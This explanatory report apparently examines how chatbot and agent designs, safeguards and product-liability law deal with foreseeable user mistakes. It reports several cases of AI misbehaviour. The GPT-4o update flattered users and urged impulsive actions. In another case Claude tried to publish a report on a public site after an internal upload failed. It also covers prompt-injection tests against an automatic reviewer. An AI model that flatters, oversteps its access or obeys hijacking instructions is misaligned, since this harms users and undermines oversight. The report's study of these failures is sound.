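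The questions were hard enough that students in a preliminary test, choosing between two options, got only 47 percent right, so participants had little knowledge with which to counter the assistant's arguments. People may resist such arguments better on familiar subjects. But people also get no feedback on many real questions. Someone who takes a useless supplement may never find out that it doesn't work, unlike a traveller with the wrong train time, who finds out at the station.

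Survey evidence on chatbot use outside the laboratory is more mixed. The survey in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (Yun and Bickmore, 2025) included 63 people who had used chatbots for health information. Thirty had followed the advice, and only 12 had checked it elsewhere. Chatbot users were less likely to check what they found than users of search engines and health websites, but also less likely to act on it. The sample is small, and the answers rely on people's memory.

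### Unsuitable tasks and invented court citations

A language model can write a fluent answer about something on which it has almost no information. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) used this tendency to study what people do with a tool unsuited to the task. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, which online text seldom mentions. The model got nearly all of the questions wrong.

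In the third experiment, people with access to the model still asked it about 5.44 of the six questions on average when no money was at stake. They answered 10 percent correctly, compared with 28 percent among people without it, but their average confidence was 75.9, compared with 29.6. They declined to answer 1 percent of the time, while people without the model declined 17 percent of the time. When a correct answer earned 10 cents and a wrong one lost 10 cents, people with the model became more careful and got 17 percent right, which was still worse than the 28 percent among people with no AI and no money at stake.

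Marcoccia and colleagues deliberately chose a weak model and unusual questions, so the results do not describe ordinary use. Several stronger models often answered all but the hardest question correctly. This creates a problem for users, because a task unsuitable for one model may be fine for another, and the answers can be worded just as confidently.

Lawyers who use a chatbot to look for precedents have a similar problem, because a model can produce a convincing reference to a case that does not exist. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* keeps a running count of court decisions that deal with such references. The count rose from 149 in June 2025 to 690 in mid-December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). The legal-technology blog Vaquill reported that it had reached 2,184 by 10 October 2026, with 1,492 of the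 cases in the United States. The database grew by about three cases a day up to mid-December 2025 and five a day after that.

These cases are stronger evidence than accusations by an opposing party, because Charlotin generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. But the count of 2,184 can't be turned into an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepared with AI. The count also misses invented material that lawyers caught before filing or that no judge noticed. Part of the growth may come from wider use of AI or closer checking by courts, so lawyers may not have become more careless.

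### Emotional reliance and signs of crisis

Talking to a chatbot about one's feelings becomes a mistake when it replaces other people or makes the user's life worse. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial in which researchers from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied this. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, and randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics.

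In a four-week trial, people who used ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier at the end, saw less of other people and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot. But participants chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have led to heavy use instead of the other way round. Average loneliness fell slightly during the trial, but there was no group without a chatbot, so the season or a holiday could explain the drop.

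The random assignment gives better evidence about design. At equal levels of use, people assigned either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, though one might expect the opposite from a more human-like product. The advantage faded among heavy users, especially with the neutral voice.

Averages can also hide a few people in serious trouble. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 3 million conversations and found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional ones.

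OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many users show signs of a crisis in a given week. At the time, the company's chief executive had put weekly users at 800 million, according to Irina Raicu of the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users. The last column assumes the shares have not changed.

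| Sign during the week | Share of users | Out of 800 million | Out of 1.2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 840,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

The rows overlap, so adding them up would count some people twice. They include people who may be in difficulty, whether or not ChatGPT has harmed them. Many would have been in distress even if they had not used it, and some may have received useful help from it.

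The estimates are uncertain because the signs are rare. If a detector wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of healthy users, the false alarms alone would exceed the whole estimate for psychosis and mania. OpenAI says that it has to tolerate some false alarms to find enough of the real cases, and that its estimates may change materially. The clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI agreed with each other only 71 to 77 percent of the time, so it is not always clear what counts as a bad reply.

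### Accidental disclosure and excessive access

The rate of accidental disclosure is harder to estimate, because transcripts seldom show what the user meant to keep private. Fang and colleagues scored how much people revealed about themselves and found that those who typed revealed more than those who spoke. They suggest that typing feels more private, particularly in public places. But their score doesn't distinguish secrets people wanted to share from those they will regret sharing. Some users may never find out that they disclosed something, such as an employee who pastes in a spreadsheet with a hidden column of salaries.

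Incident reports also miss most cases in which users give an agent too much access, much as Swedish police records miss many cyclists who fall off their bicycles. An agent with control of a whole mailbox will usually find the invoice it was asked for and do nothing else, so the user has no reason to regret the permission. The extra access matters only when the agent misunderstands an instruction or an outsider tricks it.

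### How the GPT-4o update encouraged mistakes

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that its answers were aimed too much at pleasing the user. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. If someone writes that they feel wonderful and plan to stop taking a prescribed medicine, a sycophantic model congratulates them. The mistake is the user's, but the model's design encourages it and removes a chance to correct it.

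The fault came from how OpenAI trained the model. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, the training process scores them, and the model becomes more likely to produce answers like those that scored well. The update added a score based on whether users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the influence of the main score, which had limited sycophancy.

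OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to release the update based on the users' response. It later called this "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

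Other research helps explain why users' approval was a poor measure of safety. In Zheng's experiment, people were more satisfied with the assistant that asked questions, although they let more of its errors through. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians saw clear differences between the health answers of several models, while ten laypeople rated them all about equally well. Jones and colleagues found that flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion. A company that trains its model on approval can therefore end up rewarding answers that users are bad at judging.

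As with Waymo's school bus fault, one release spread the same flaw very widely, and one correction removed it. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that some 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT at the time, but does not estimate how many of them acted on bad advice. The episode therefore shows how a design can cause mistakes, but not how many it caused.

### From rates to numbers of people

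Even a very low error rate affects many people when a product has 1.2 billion weekly users. If one user in 100,000 makes a serious error in a given week, that is 12,000 errors a week, or about 624,000 a year.

The rate in this calculation is an assumption, but one can see what it would take to produce it. Suppose that each week one user in 2,000 asks a question to which a wrong answer could do serious harm. The chatbot gets one in 20 of these wrong, and 40 percent of the users accept the wrong answer:

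1/2,000 × 1/20 × 0.4 = 1/100,000

Only the last factor has much experimental support, and Zheng's 39 percent comes from people choosing things such as earbuds and apartments. The formula still helps in judging design changes. For example, if clarifying questions raise the share of errors that users accept from 39 to 52 percent, they must cut the chatbot's errors by a quarter to keep the number of accepted errors from rising.

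Most errors, even serious ones, may do no lasting harm. If one in 100 caused lasting harm, 12,000 errors a week would lead to 6,240 such cases a year, or about 0.5 per 100,000 users. Road crashes in Sweden kill 1.9 people per 100,000 inhabitants a year. The invented chatbot total is therefore large mainly because so many people use the product.

Individual cases can show that a harm is possible, but they cannot replace the missing rates. *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet* (Illingworth, 2026) retells the story of a 60-year-old who consulted ChatGPT and then ate sodium bromide instead of table salt for three months. He began to hallucinate and spent three weeks in hospital, with a bromide level more than 200 times the top of the normal range. When Illingworth put the question to four chatbots in October 2026, none repeated the mistake. This suggests that the error has become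 less likely, but it doesn't show how common similar errors are. Lawsuits that blame chatbots for deaths are even weaker evidence until a court has tested the allegations.

A count of errors also doesn't show what people would have done without a chatbot. In the trial by Bean and colleagues, most people in the control group chose the wrong response too, so some of those 12,000 users might have made the same mistake with a search engine.

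## Which chatbot designs limit the harm from user mistakes?

A chatbot has several chances to protect the child whose parent types a weight of 40 and means pounds. The child weighs about 18 kg, so at 15 mg per kilogram, a common single dose of paracetamol, the right amount is about 270 mg. A chatbot that assumes kilograms will recommend 600 mg. One such dose would probably do no lasting harm, but repeating it every few hours for several days could damage the child's liver. Designers can therefore still limit the harm after the wrong answer, just as the road version of the safety chain continues after the crash.

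### Asking for the missing fact

The parent is unlikely to volunteer the unit. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) points out that users rarely know which facts a model lacks, and that a model can assume a value without saying so and answer confidently.

Chatbots can be designed to ask for facts that users leave out. For *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), a Google team had 130 people take their own health questions to two chatbots, an ordinary one and one redesigned to seek missing facts. In the conversations that participants shared, the ordinary chatbot asked a specific clarifying question in 8 percent of its first replies, and the redesigned one did so in 88 percent. Participants found the redesigned chatbot more helpful and better tailored to them, but they had no clear preference about which to use next time. The study measured satisfaction, so it does not show whether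 the redesigned chatbot's answers were more accurate.

People can also overlook the question. In an earlier round of the same research, when a chatbot included questions with a full reply, only one of ten participants directly answered them. Some had not noticed the questions, and one thought they were rhetorical. When another version asked questions for four turns before answering, all ten participants responded, and eight preferred it to a version that answered immediately. A chatbot should therefore ask for the unit and wait for the user's response before giving a dose.

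Models do not reliably detect missing information. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 medical conversations and gave the shortened conversations to four models. The stricter of two independent clinicians judged that only 52 percent of 50 sampled replies dealt appropriately with the gap. The test was imperfect because some of the shortened messages could still be answered. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) found that newer models were better at seeking information about clinical cases, but that performance did not exceed 68 percent.

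Developers can instruct a model to be careful, but the results are mixed. HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info* reports an experiment with 300 queries that each contained one invented medical detail, such as a fictitious disease. A one-line warning sharply reduced the model's false claims about these details. But in *Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need* (2026), researchers told six models to avoid a list of known errors when helping patients, and on average 47.5 percent of the answers still contained at least one. A fixed rule is safer than an instruction for an omission as common and dangerous as a missing unit. For example, the product can refuse to calculate a dose until the user has chosen pounds or kilograms.

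Even then, the answer should repeat the weight ("for a child of 18 kg, or 40 lb"), because clarifying questions can make people check the answer less. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, people accepted 60 percent of answers containing an error when the error was on a topic the assistant had asked about, and 43 percent when it was on another topic.

### Showing sources and uncertainty

A link to an official dosing table could also expose the error. Experiments in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that adding sources to answers made people less likely to rely on wrong ones and more likely to rely on right ones.

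Most people, however, do not open the links. In a user study for *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), ChatGPT got the most engagement of the chatbots tested, yet participants clicked on its references only about 12 percent of the time and were still highly satisfied. Having a source at hand may not be enough for people to catch an error. In a pilot study, Zheng and colleagues gave 21 people an answer that contradicted its own source, and only one identified the error.

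*When Should I Trust This?* (2026) notes that links can also misrepresent the original or lead to a source that does not exist, and cites evidence that the presence of sources makes people more confident. In the paracetamol example, the dose could be wrong even if the table were accurate, because the mistake is in the weight. The parent would notice the mistake more easily if the chatbot showed the usual dose for the child's age next to its own result.

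Another approach is to show how uncertain the model is. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with a model's answers, half of them wrong. The effect depended on the format:

| What people saw | Effect compared with no uncertainty display |
|---|---|
| Uncertain words highlighted in red | They agreed with the model more often |
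| A score for each step of the reasoning | They were less confident in their own answers and checked other sources less |
| One score for the whole answer | They were less confident in their own answers |

None of the three reliably made people's answers more accurate. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for marking uncertain passages, suggests that such displays can mislead readers, who may infer that somebody has checked the unmarked text. Methods that look for inconsistency between a model's answers also miss false claims that the model repeats every time. If a chatbot wrongly assumes that a weight is in kilograms, its answer may not be marked as uncertain, because the arithmetic (40 times 15 is 600) is correct.

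### General disclaimers and specific warnings

The most common warning is a line such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) tested it on 186 medical students. The students diagnosed three ambiguous cases, then read advice attributed to ChatGPT that disagreed with their diagnoses. They changed their diagnosis 15.9 percent of the time with the warning and 15.3 percent without it. They seldom followed the advice in either group, so the warning had little to prevent, and the sample was too small to rule out a moderate effect.

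*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) reports the same result with a larger sample and a more persuasive text. In the first experiment, with 603 Americans, some participants read a one-sided AI-written article on economics. ChatGPT's disclaimer did not significantly reduce the article's influence. A longer explanation of why AI-written text can be false lowered people's trust in such text in general, but it did not significantly reduce the article's influence either.

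Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, tested more detailed warnings by showing some of their 500 participants a series of cards about specific risks of language models. These participants' average trust in AI for health information was 2.73 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.13 among those who saw only a general disclaimer. The cards made people more confident about deciding when to use a model only if they already knew more about AI. The experiment did not test whether anybody rejected a wrong answer. Lower trust could lead a parent to reject a wrong medicine dose, but it could also lead the parent to ignore a correct one.

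A result from Zheng and colleagues helps explain why vague warnings achieve little. Participants who later reported noticing the specific error had accepted the flawed paragraph 24 percent of the time. Those who had only suspected that something was wrong accepted it 90 percent of the time, almost as often as those who had noticed nothing (92 percent). A general disclaimer can at best create that kind of suspicion. Repetition weakens the disclaimer further, and some users may even take it as a sign of honesty, according to *The Transparency Trap* (2026).

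AI companies have dropped many of their medical disclaimers. O'Donnell's *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors* quotes a researcher, Pat Pataranutaporn, who thinks dropping them makes people worry less about false advice and use the products more. If disclaimers have as little effect as these trials suggest, removing them may not have made users much less safe, but the trials did not test a chatbot that tells a patient it is not a doctor.

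In the paracetamol example, a useful warning would identify the problem before the parent acts: "600 mg is about twice the usual dose for a five-year-old. How old is your child?" Researchers use the term "cognitive forcing function" for a design that makes people stop and think. Such a design might ask users for their own judgement before showing the model's, or ask them why the model could be wrong. According to a research review in *AI Watchdog* (2026), these designs reduce overreliance more consistently than explanations do, at least in one-off decisions. Across five studies with 731 people, explanations helped only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task alone.

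*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites earlier work in which the designs that reduced overreliance most were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome. A parent would probably accept an extra question about a dose but not about a recipe.

Training users is an alternative to interrupting them. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), students who had attended a workshop asked follow-up questions after accepting a vague prompt in 59.2 percent of cases, compared with 27.9 percent for other students. But trained users can still be misled. NEJM Clinician summarizes a trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received ChatGPT suggestions with deliberate errors reasoned significantly less well about six cases than those who received correct suggestions. Because every physician had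 taken the course, the trial cannot show how much it helped.

People also need to know what to check. Helming and Marsh (2026), in *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers*, found that many guidelines for government staff tell them to check a chatbot's output without specifying what to look for beyond factual errors and obvious bias. The warning "Check important info" has the same weakness. A more useful warning for a parent asking about a child's dose would be "Check the weight and the maximum dose on the packet."

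### Crisis referral, break reminders and protections for children

If the parent ignores the warning, the chatbot can still refuse to give a dose above a fixed maximum and offer the number of a poison helpline. Similarly, when somebody writes about suicide, chatbots are supposed to recognize the danger, withhold information about methods, and direct the person to a crisis line or someone they trust.

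These safeguards can weaken as a conversation goes on. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when somebody first mentioned suicide, but give a harmful answer after many messages. This is serious because people who rely on a chatbot emotionally are likely to have long conversations with it.

In October 2025, OpenAI reported that an updated model behaved as intended in 91 percent of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about self-harm and suicide, up from 77 percent for the previous version. The updated model still failed in about one in eleven of these conversations. On a separate test, OpenAI reported over 95 percent reliability in long conversations. The company wrote and graded both tests, and they measure what the model writes, not whether users get help.

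ChatGPT has also suggested breaks during long sessions since August 2025. A user can dismiss the reminder and carry on, much as a driver can ignore a car's speeding alert. The reminder may help someone who has lost track of time, but it is less likely to help someone who has nobody else to talk to. The four-week trial of ChatGPT and loneliness varied voices and topics but not breaks, so it doesn't show whether reminders work.

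To give children stricter protections, a company has to know which users are children. In January 2026, OpenAI began estimating users' ages from signals such as how long an account has existed and when it is active. ChatGPT restricts certain content for users classified as probably under 18, and adults who are misclassified can prove their age, for example with a selfie.

A chatbot that restricts users it identifies as minors can restrict adults by mistake and still miss some minors. Suppose it has 100 million adult users and 10 million users under 18, and its system correctly identifies 90 percent of the minors but wrongly flags 5 percent of the adults. It would restrict 9 million minors and 5 million adults, and treat 1 million minors as adults. More than a third of the restricted users would be adults, who would have to accept a less useful product or provide proof of age.

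Collecting that proof creates a privacy risk. In October 2025, the chat platform Discord disclosed that a breach at an outside company might have exposed photos of identity documents that about 70,000 users had submitted to appeal decisions about their age.

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. A parent who links accounts with a teenager can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and switch off features such as voice and memory. If the system detects signs of possible self-harm, trained staff review the case and may alert the parent. This process could bring help in time, but strangers may read a teenager's most private messages, and some teenagers may stop confiding in anyone if they expect an alert. The controls work only if the family sets them up. A teenager can also use a different chatbot or unlink the account, though the parent is notified of the unlinking.

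### Do people read permission requests?

An AI agent can act on the wrong dose if the parent has asked it to order the medicine, put reminders in the family calendar and send instructions to the babysitter. The usual safeguard is a prompt asking the parent to allow each step.

The best data on approval prompts come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Its users approve 97 percent of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users approve without reading. But users reject 39 percent of the whole plans that Claude presents for approval, so they do object when they have something meaningful to judge.

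Anthropic also commissioned a more direct test, in which an outside firm had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The testers had less to lose than ordinary users because they were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic had an interest in the result because it was making the case for a product that replaces the prompts. Still, a failure rate of about 86 percent is very high for a safeguard that depends on users reading one line.

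*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the command would do. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they grew less careful over time and clicked through familiar prompts.

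Even a user who reads a confirmation prompt carefully may lack the information to decide whether to approve it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most prompts show a raw command on a single line. The danger may also lie in an earlier step, a problem that *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) examines. For example, "Send the instructions to the babysitter?" looks harmless to a parent who does not know that the instructions contain the wrong dose.

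### Replacing the reader with an automatic reviewer

In August 2026, Anthropic made an automatic reviewer the default for many Claude Code users. This reviewer, a separate model, examines risky actions and blocks those that seem destructive or go beyond what the user asked for. It blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands shown to 1,053 testers, and its performance did not decline during long sessions.

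The classifier did somewhat less well on real cases. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version missed 17 percent of 52 actions in which Claude had overstepped its instructions. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9 and 30 percent. In most of the misses, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Someone who asks an agent to "clean up" a project, for example, has not necessarily agreed to delete its history.

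The same tests give an unusually clear measure of false alarms. The classifier has a fast first stage and a slower second stage that reconsiders whatever the first one flags. Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 actions are dangerous, which is an invented rate. The error rates that Anthropic measured would then lead to the following results:

| | Dangerous actions blocked | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
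| Fast stage alone | About 9 of 10 | About 850 |
| Both stages | About 8 of 10 | About 40 |

Without the second stage, the reviewer would stop about one more dangerous action but make about 800 more needless refusals. Users would probably switch the reviewer off if it interrupted them that often. After a block, Claude usually tries a safer route, so most false alarms cause little disruption.

An automatic reviewer must also handle attacks in which outsiders hide instructions in a web page or document to hijack the agent. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 such attacks succeeded against three of its models with the reviewer on. But only 0.09 percent succeeded on average against its latest models without the reviewer, so the test provides little evidence of what the reviewer adds.

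*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) criticizes commercial agents for making users choose between endless prompts and an automatic reviewer they can barely control. The automatic reviewer compares favourably with people who click "approve" out of habit, but Anthropic itself advises against replacing careful human review with it for high-stakes systems.

### Spending caps, narrow permissions and undo

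Some safeguards limit the damage even if neither the user nor a model notices the mistake. If the parent's agent can spend at most $30 a day, a misunderstood order costs at most $30 that day. If the agent can read only messages from one company, it cannot leak the rest of the mailbox while looking for an invoice.

Programmers use a stronger version called a sandbox, a part of the computer that an agent cannot leave. Actions inside it can do little harm, so the agent does not have to ask permission for them. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* cites Anthropic's figure that a sandbox reduced Claude Code's permission prompts by 84 percent. The user can then give more attention to the remaining prompts. However, a sandbox takes effort to set up, and an agent that needs the internet or other parts of the computer has to work outside it.

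A limit on a single tool can fail because agents look for another way to do the task. In one case at Anthropic, Claude could not upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, and an automatic reviewer stopped it. Limits should therefore apply to the consequences of an action, whichever tool the agent uses. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) proposes letting people write plain-language rules about spending, sending, deleting and access to private information.

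Previews and delays give the user time to notice an error. For example, an agent writing to a babysitter could show the parent the full message, then wait ten minutes before sending it. A parent who only skims the preview can still cancel the message if they realize the mistake during the delay, but the wait is a nuisance when the babysitter needs the instructions immediately.

An agent may not need to ask permission for an action that the user can undo. Claude Code's automatic mode lets the agent edit a project's files without review, because programmers can inspect the changes in the project's version history. For other actions, *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission prompts should show whether the user could recover from the action. A parent can delete a calendar entry and usually cancel an order, but cannot undo a dose that a babysitter has given because of the agent's message.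 The agent should therefore ask the parent before sending the message, but not before changing the calendar.

### Telling users afterwards

If the company discovers that its chatbot has been reading pounds as kilograms, correcting the software protects only parents who ask afterward. The company also needs to message parents whom the chatbot has already told the wrong dose, because they may give their child another dose that night.

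In the second experiment by Spearing and colleagues, a correction that addressed the misleading article's content reduced the article's influence, unlike the earlier warnings. Only people who had received both the correction and an advance explanation of why AI-written text can be false showed no remaining influence. The article was about economics, and a parent would presumably take a warning about a child's medicine more seriously. Still, the result supports using a specific message ("we calculated your child's dose from the wrong unit; do not give 600 mg again") rather than a notice that some answers may have been inaccurate.

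The message should also offer a person to talk to, such as a pharmacist or a poison helpline, since the parent now has reason to doubt the chatbot. To send it, the company must keep conversations, search them for the error and know how to reach the user. That conflicts with privacy, and the company may have no way to contact someone who used the chatbot without an account. A compromise would be to keep health conversations for a few weeks, long enough to catch a repeated overdose.

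### How much do several safeguards help together?

Suppose that a chatbot has three safeguards against wrong doses and that each misses 10 percent of mistakes. If they fail independently, the share of mistakes that gets past all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or 0.1 percent. Out of 10,000 mistakes, 10 get through. If all three miss exactly the same mistakes, 10 percent get through, or 1,000. The second and third safeguards then add nothing.

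Even a partial overlap in what the safeguards miss can remove most of the benefit. If none of the safeguards can detect 5 percent of mistakes, at least 500 of the 10,000 get through, even if the safeguards catch everything else. That is 50 times as many as would be expected if the safeguards failed independently.

In the paracetamol example, one safeguard could compare the dose with the maximum for the child's weight, and another could have a second model review the answer. Both would approve 600 mg if they also treated 40 as kilograms. Asking for the child's age could reveal the error, because few five-year-olds weigh 40 kg.

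The figures from Anthropic on the 1,053 dangerous commands make it possible to check the overlap between a human and an automatic reviewer:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

The classifier alone missed 116 commands, or 11.0 percent. Requiring a tester's approval as well would have reduced this to 110, or 10.4 percent. If the testers' misses had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116, but they caught only 6. Testers were less likely to catch the commands that the classifier missed, perhaps because those commands showed fewer obvious signs of danger.

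Using several AI models does not guarantee independent judgments either. In Afrasyab's study, four models from four companies judged how well replies handled missing information. Each model approved between 66 and 84 percent of the sample, while the stricter clinician approved 52 percent of the same replies. A company that uses one model to check another may therefore rate its chatbot as safer than a doctor would.

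Extra safeguards also add false alarms. If each of the three wrongly interrupts 5 percent of harmless questions, and they do so independently, then

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 0.14

so about one harmless question in seven meets a needless refusal or warning. Independence, which makes the safeguards so much better at catching mistakes, also makes this cost almost three times as high as with one safeguard. A parent may well put up with that for questions about medicine, but a chatbot that applied all three checks to every question would teach people to click through them.

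## Who is legally responsible when a user's mistake was foreseeable?

If a chatbot gives a parent the wrong dose, the company can argue in court that the parent left out the unit and never checked the packet. In American and European product law, this argument usually reduces what the company owes rather than defeating the claim, if the company could have predicted the mistake and reasonably designed for it.

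### Foreseeable misuse

American carmakers used to argue that they had no duty to design for crashes because crashing was not an intended use of a car. A federal appeals court accepted this argument in Evans v. General Motors (1966), but another rejected it two years later in Larsen v. General Motors. The steering column of a Chevrolet Corvair had struck Erling Larsen's head in a head-on collision. Larsen blamed the car only for his injury, not for the collision. The court held that carmakers know collisions will happen and must take reasonable care not to make the injuries worse. Most American courts later agreed, so part of the reasoning behind Vision Zero entered American law well before 1997.

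Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (1998), a summary of American law that courts often follow, a product's design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product is not reasonably safe without it. A foreseeable mistake alone is therefore not enough to make a product defective. Knife makers can foresee that users will cut their fingers, but a knife that could not cut would be useless. A warning that leaves much of the danger in place is no substitute for a safer design, because users may be inattentive or never see the warning.

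In the paracetamol example, a chatbot that asks for the unit is a reasonable alternative, because asking takes almost no effort and the confusion is common. The claim would be harder to win if the parent had typed "40 kg", because the chatbot would have had to detect that the weight did not fit the child's age.

A company can also foresee more user mistakes if it records how people use its product. A kettle maker rarely learns how people use its kettles, but a chatbot company can search its conversations and a carmaker can download data from its cars. After NHTSA had reviewed hundreds of Autopilot crashes, Tesla could hardly argue that driver inattention was unforeseeable. Holding companies responsible for foreseeable mistakes could discourage them from looking for problems, because a record of a known fault can become evidence against them.

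### How courts divide the damages

Under comparative fault, a court gives each party a share of the responsibility and divides the damages accordingly. California's supreme court extended this to defective products in Daly v. General Motors (1978). The driver in that case died when the door of his Opel opened in a crash and he fell out. There was evidence that he had been drinking and had not used his shoulder belt. The court decided that a user's fault should reduce the damages in such a claim but not defeat it.

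Suppose a partly automated car fails to brake while its driver is looking at a phone. The driver and a pedestrian each suffer harm worth $1 million, and a jury finds the driver 70 percent responsible and the carmaker 30 percent. American states differ on what the carmaker then owes:

| Who claims | Rule in that state | Carmaker pays |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | Fault reduces the award in proportion | $300,000 |
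| Driver | Anyone more than half at fault gets nothing | $0 |
| Pedestrian | Each party pays only its own share | $300,000 |
| Pedestrian | The pedestrian can collect everything from either party | Up to $1 million |

Under the last rule, the carmaker can try to recover $700,000 from the driver, but bears the risk that the driver can't pay. Under the rule above it, the pedestrian bears that risk.

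Dividing damages can also weaken the incentive to fix a design. Suppose a $5 million redesign would prevent ten such injuries to pedestrians, with damages totaling $10 million. A carmaker that had to pay all the damages would save money by redesigning the car. If it pays only 30 percent, it owes $3 million, so leaving the car unchanged is $2 million cheaper. Bad publicity, a regulator or punitive damages, which a court adds as punishment, can still make the redesign worthwhile for the carmaker.

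### The Benavides verdict against Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida with Autopilot on when he bent down to pick up his phone. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng, 2026), in *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡*, reports that the car ran a red light and a stop sign at about 100 km/h and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

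In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. It valued the harm at $129 million, which made Tesla's share

0.33 × $129 million ≈ $43 million

The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages. That more than offset the reduction for McGee's fault and brought Tesla's total to about $243 million, nearly twice the value of the harm.

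Tesla argued that McGee alone had caused the crash, because he was pressing the accelerator and had overridden the car's speed control. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla let people use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and encouraged them to trust it too much. Electrek, which is sharply critical of Tesla over the case, writes that McGee believed Autopilot would prevent a crash and so thought he could be on his phone.

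Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, and others filed briefs supporting Tesla in July 2026, and the Chamber's page on the case, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), listed the appeal as pending in August. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the punitive award has "no legal basis" and stresses that the jury held the driver primarily responsible. The driver's larger share does not settle whether Tesla should be punished, because the jury had to decide both how much each party contributed to the crash and whether Tesla behaved badly enough to deserve punishment, and a company can do so even if it contributed less than the driver.

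The Chamber also objects to any duty to fit safety features that are not standard in the industry. If courts agreed, a carmaker could defend weak driver monitoring by showing that its competitors' monitoring was weak too. Most systems that the IIHS rated in 2024 had weak monitoring. American courts have long distrusted the defence that a company did what its industry usually does. In the T.J. Hooper case of 1932, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the forecast. Few tugs carried such radios, but the court held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an available safeguard.

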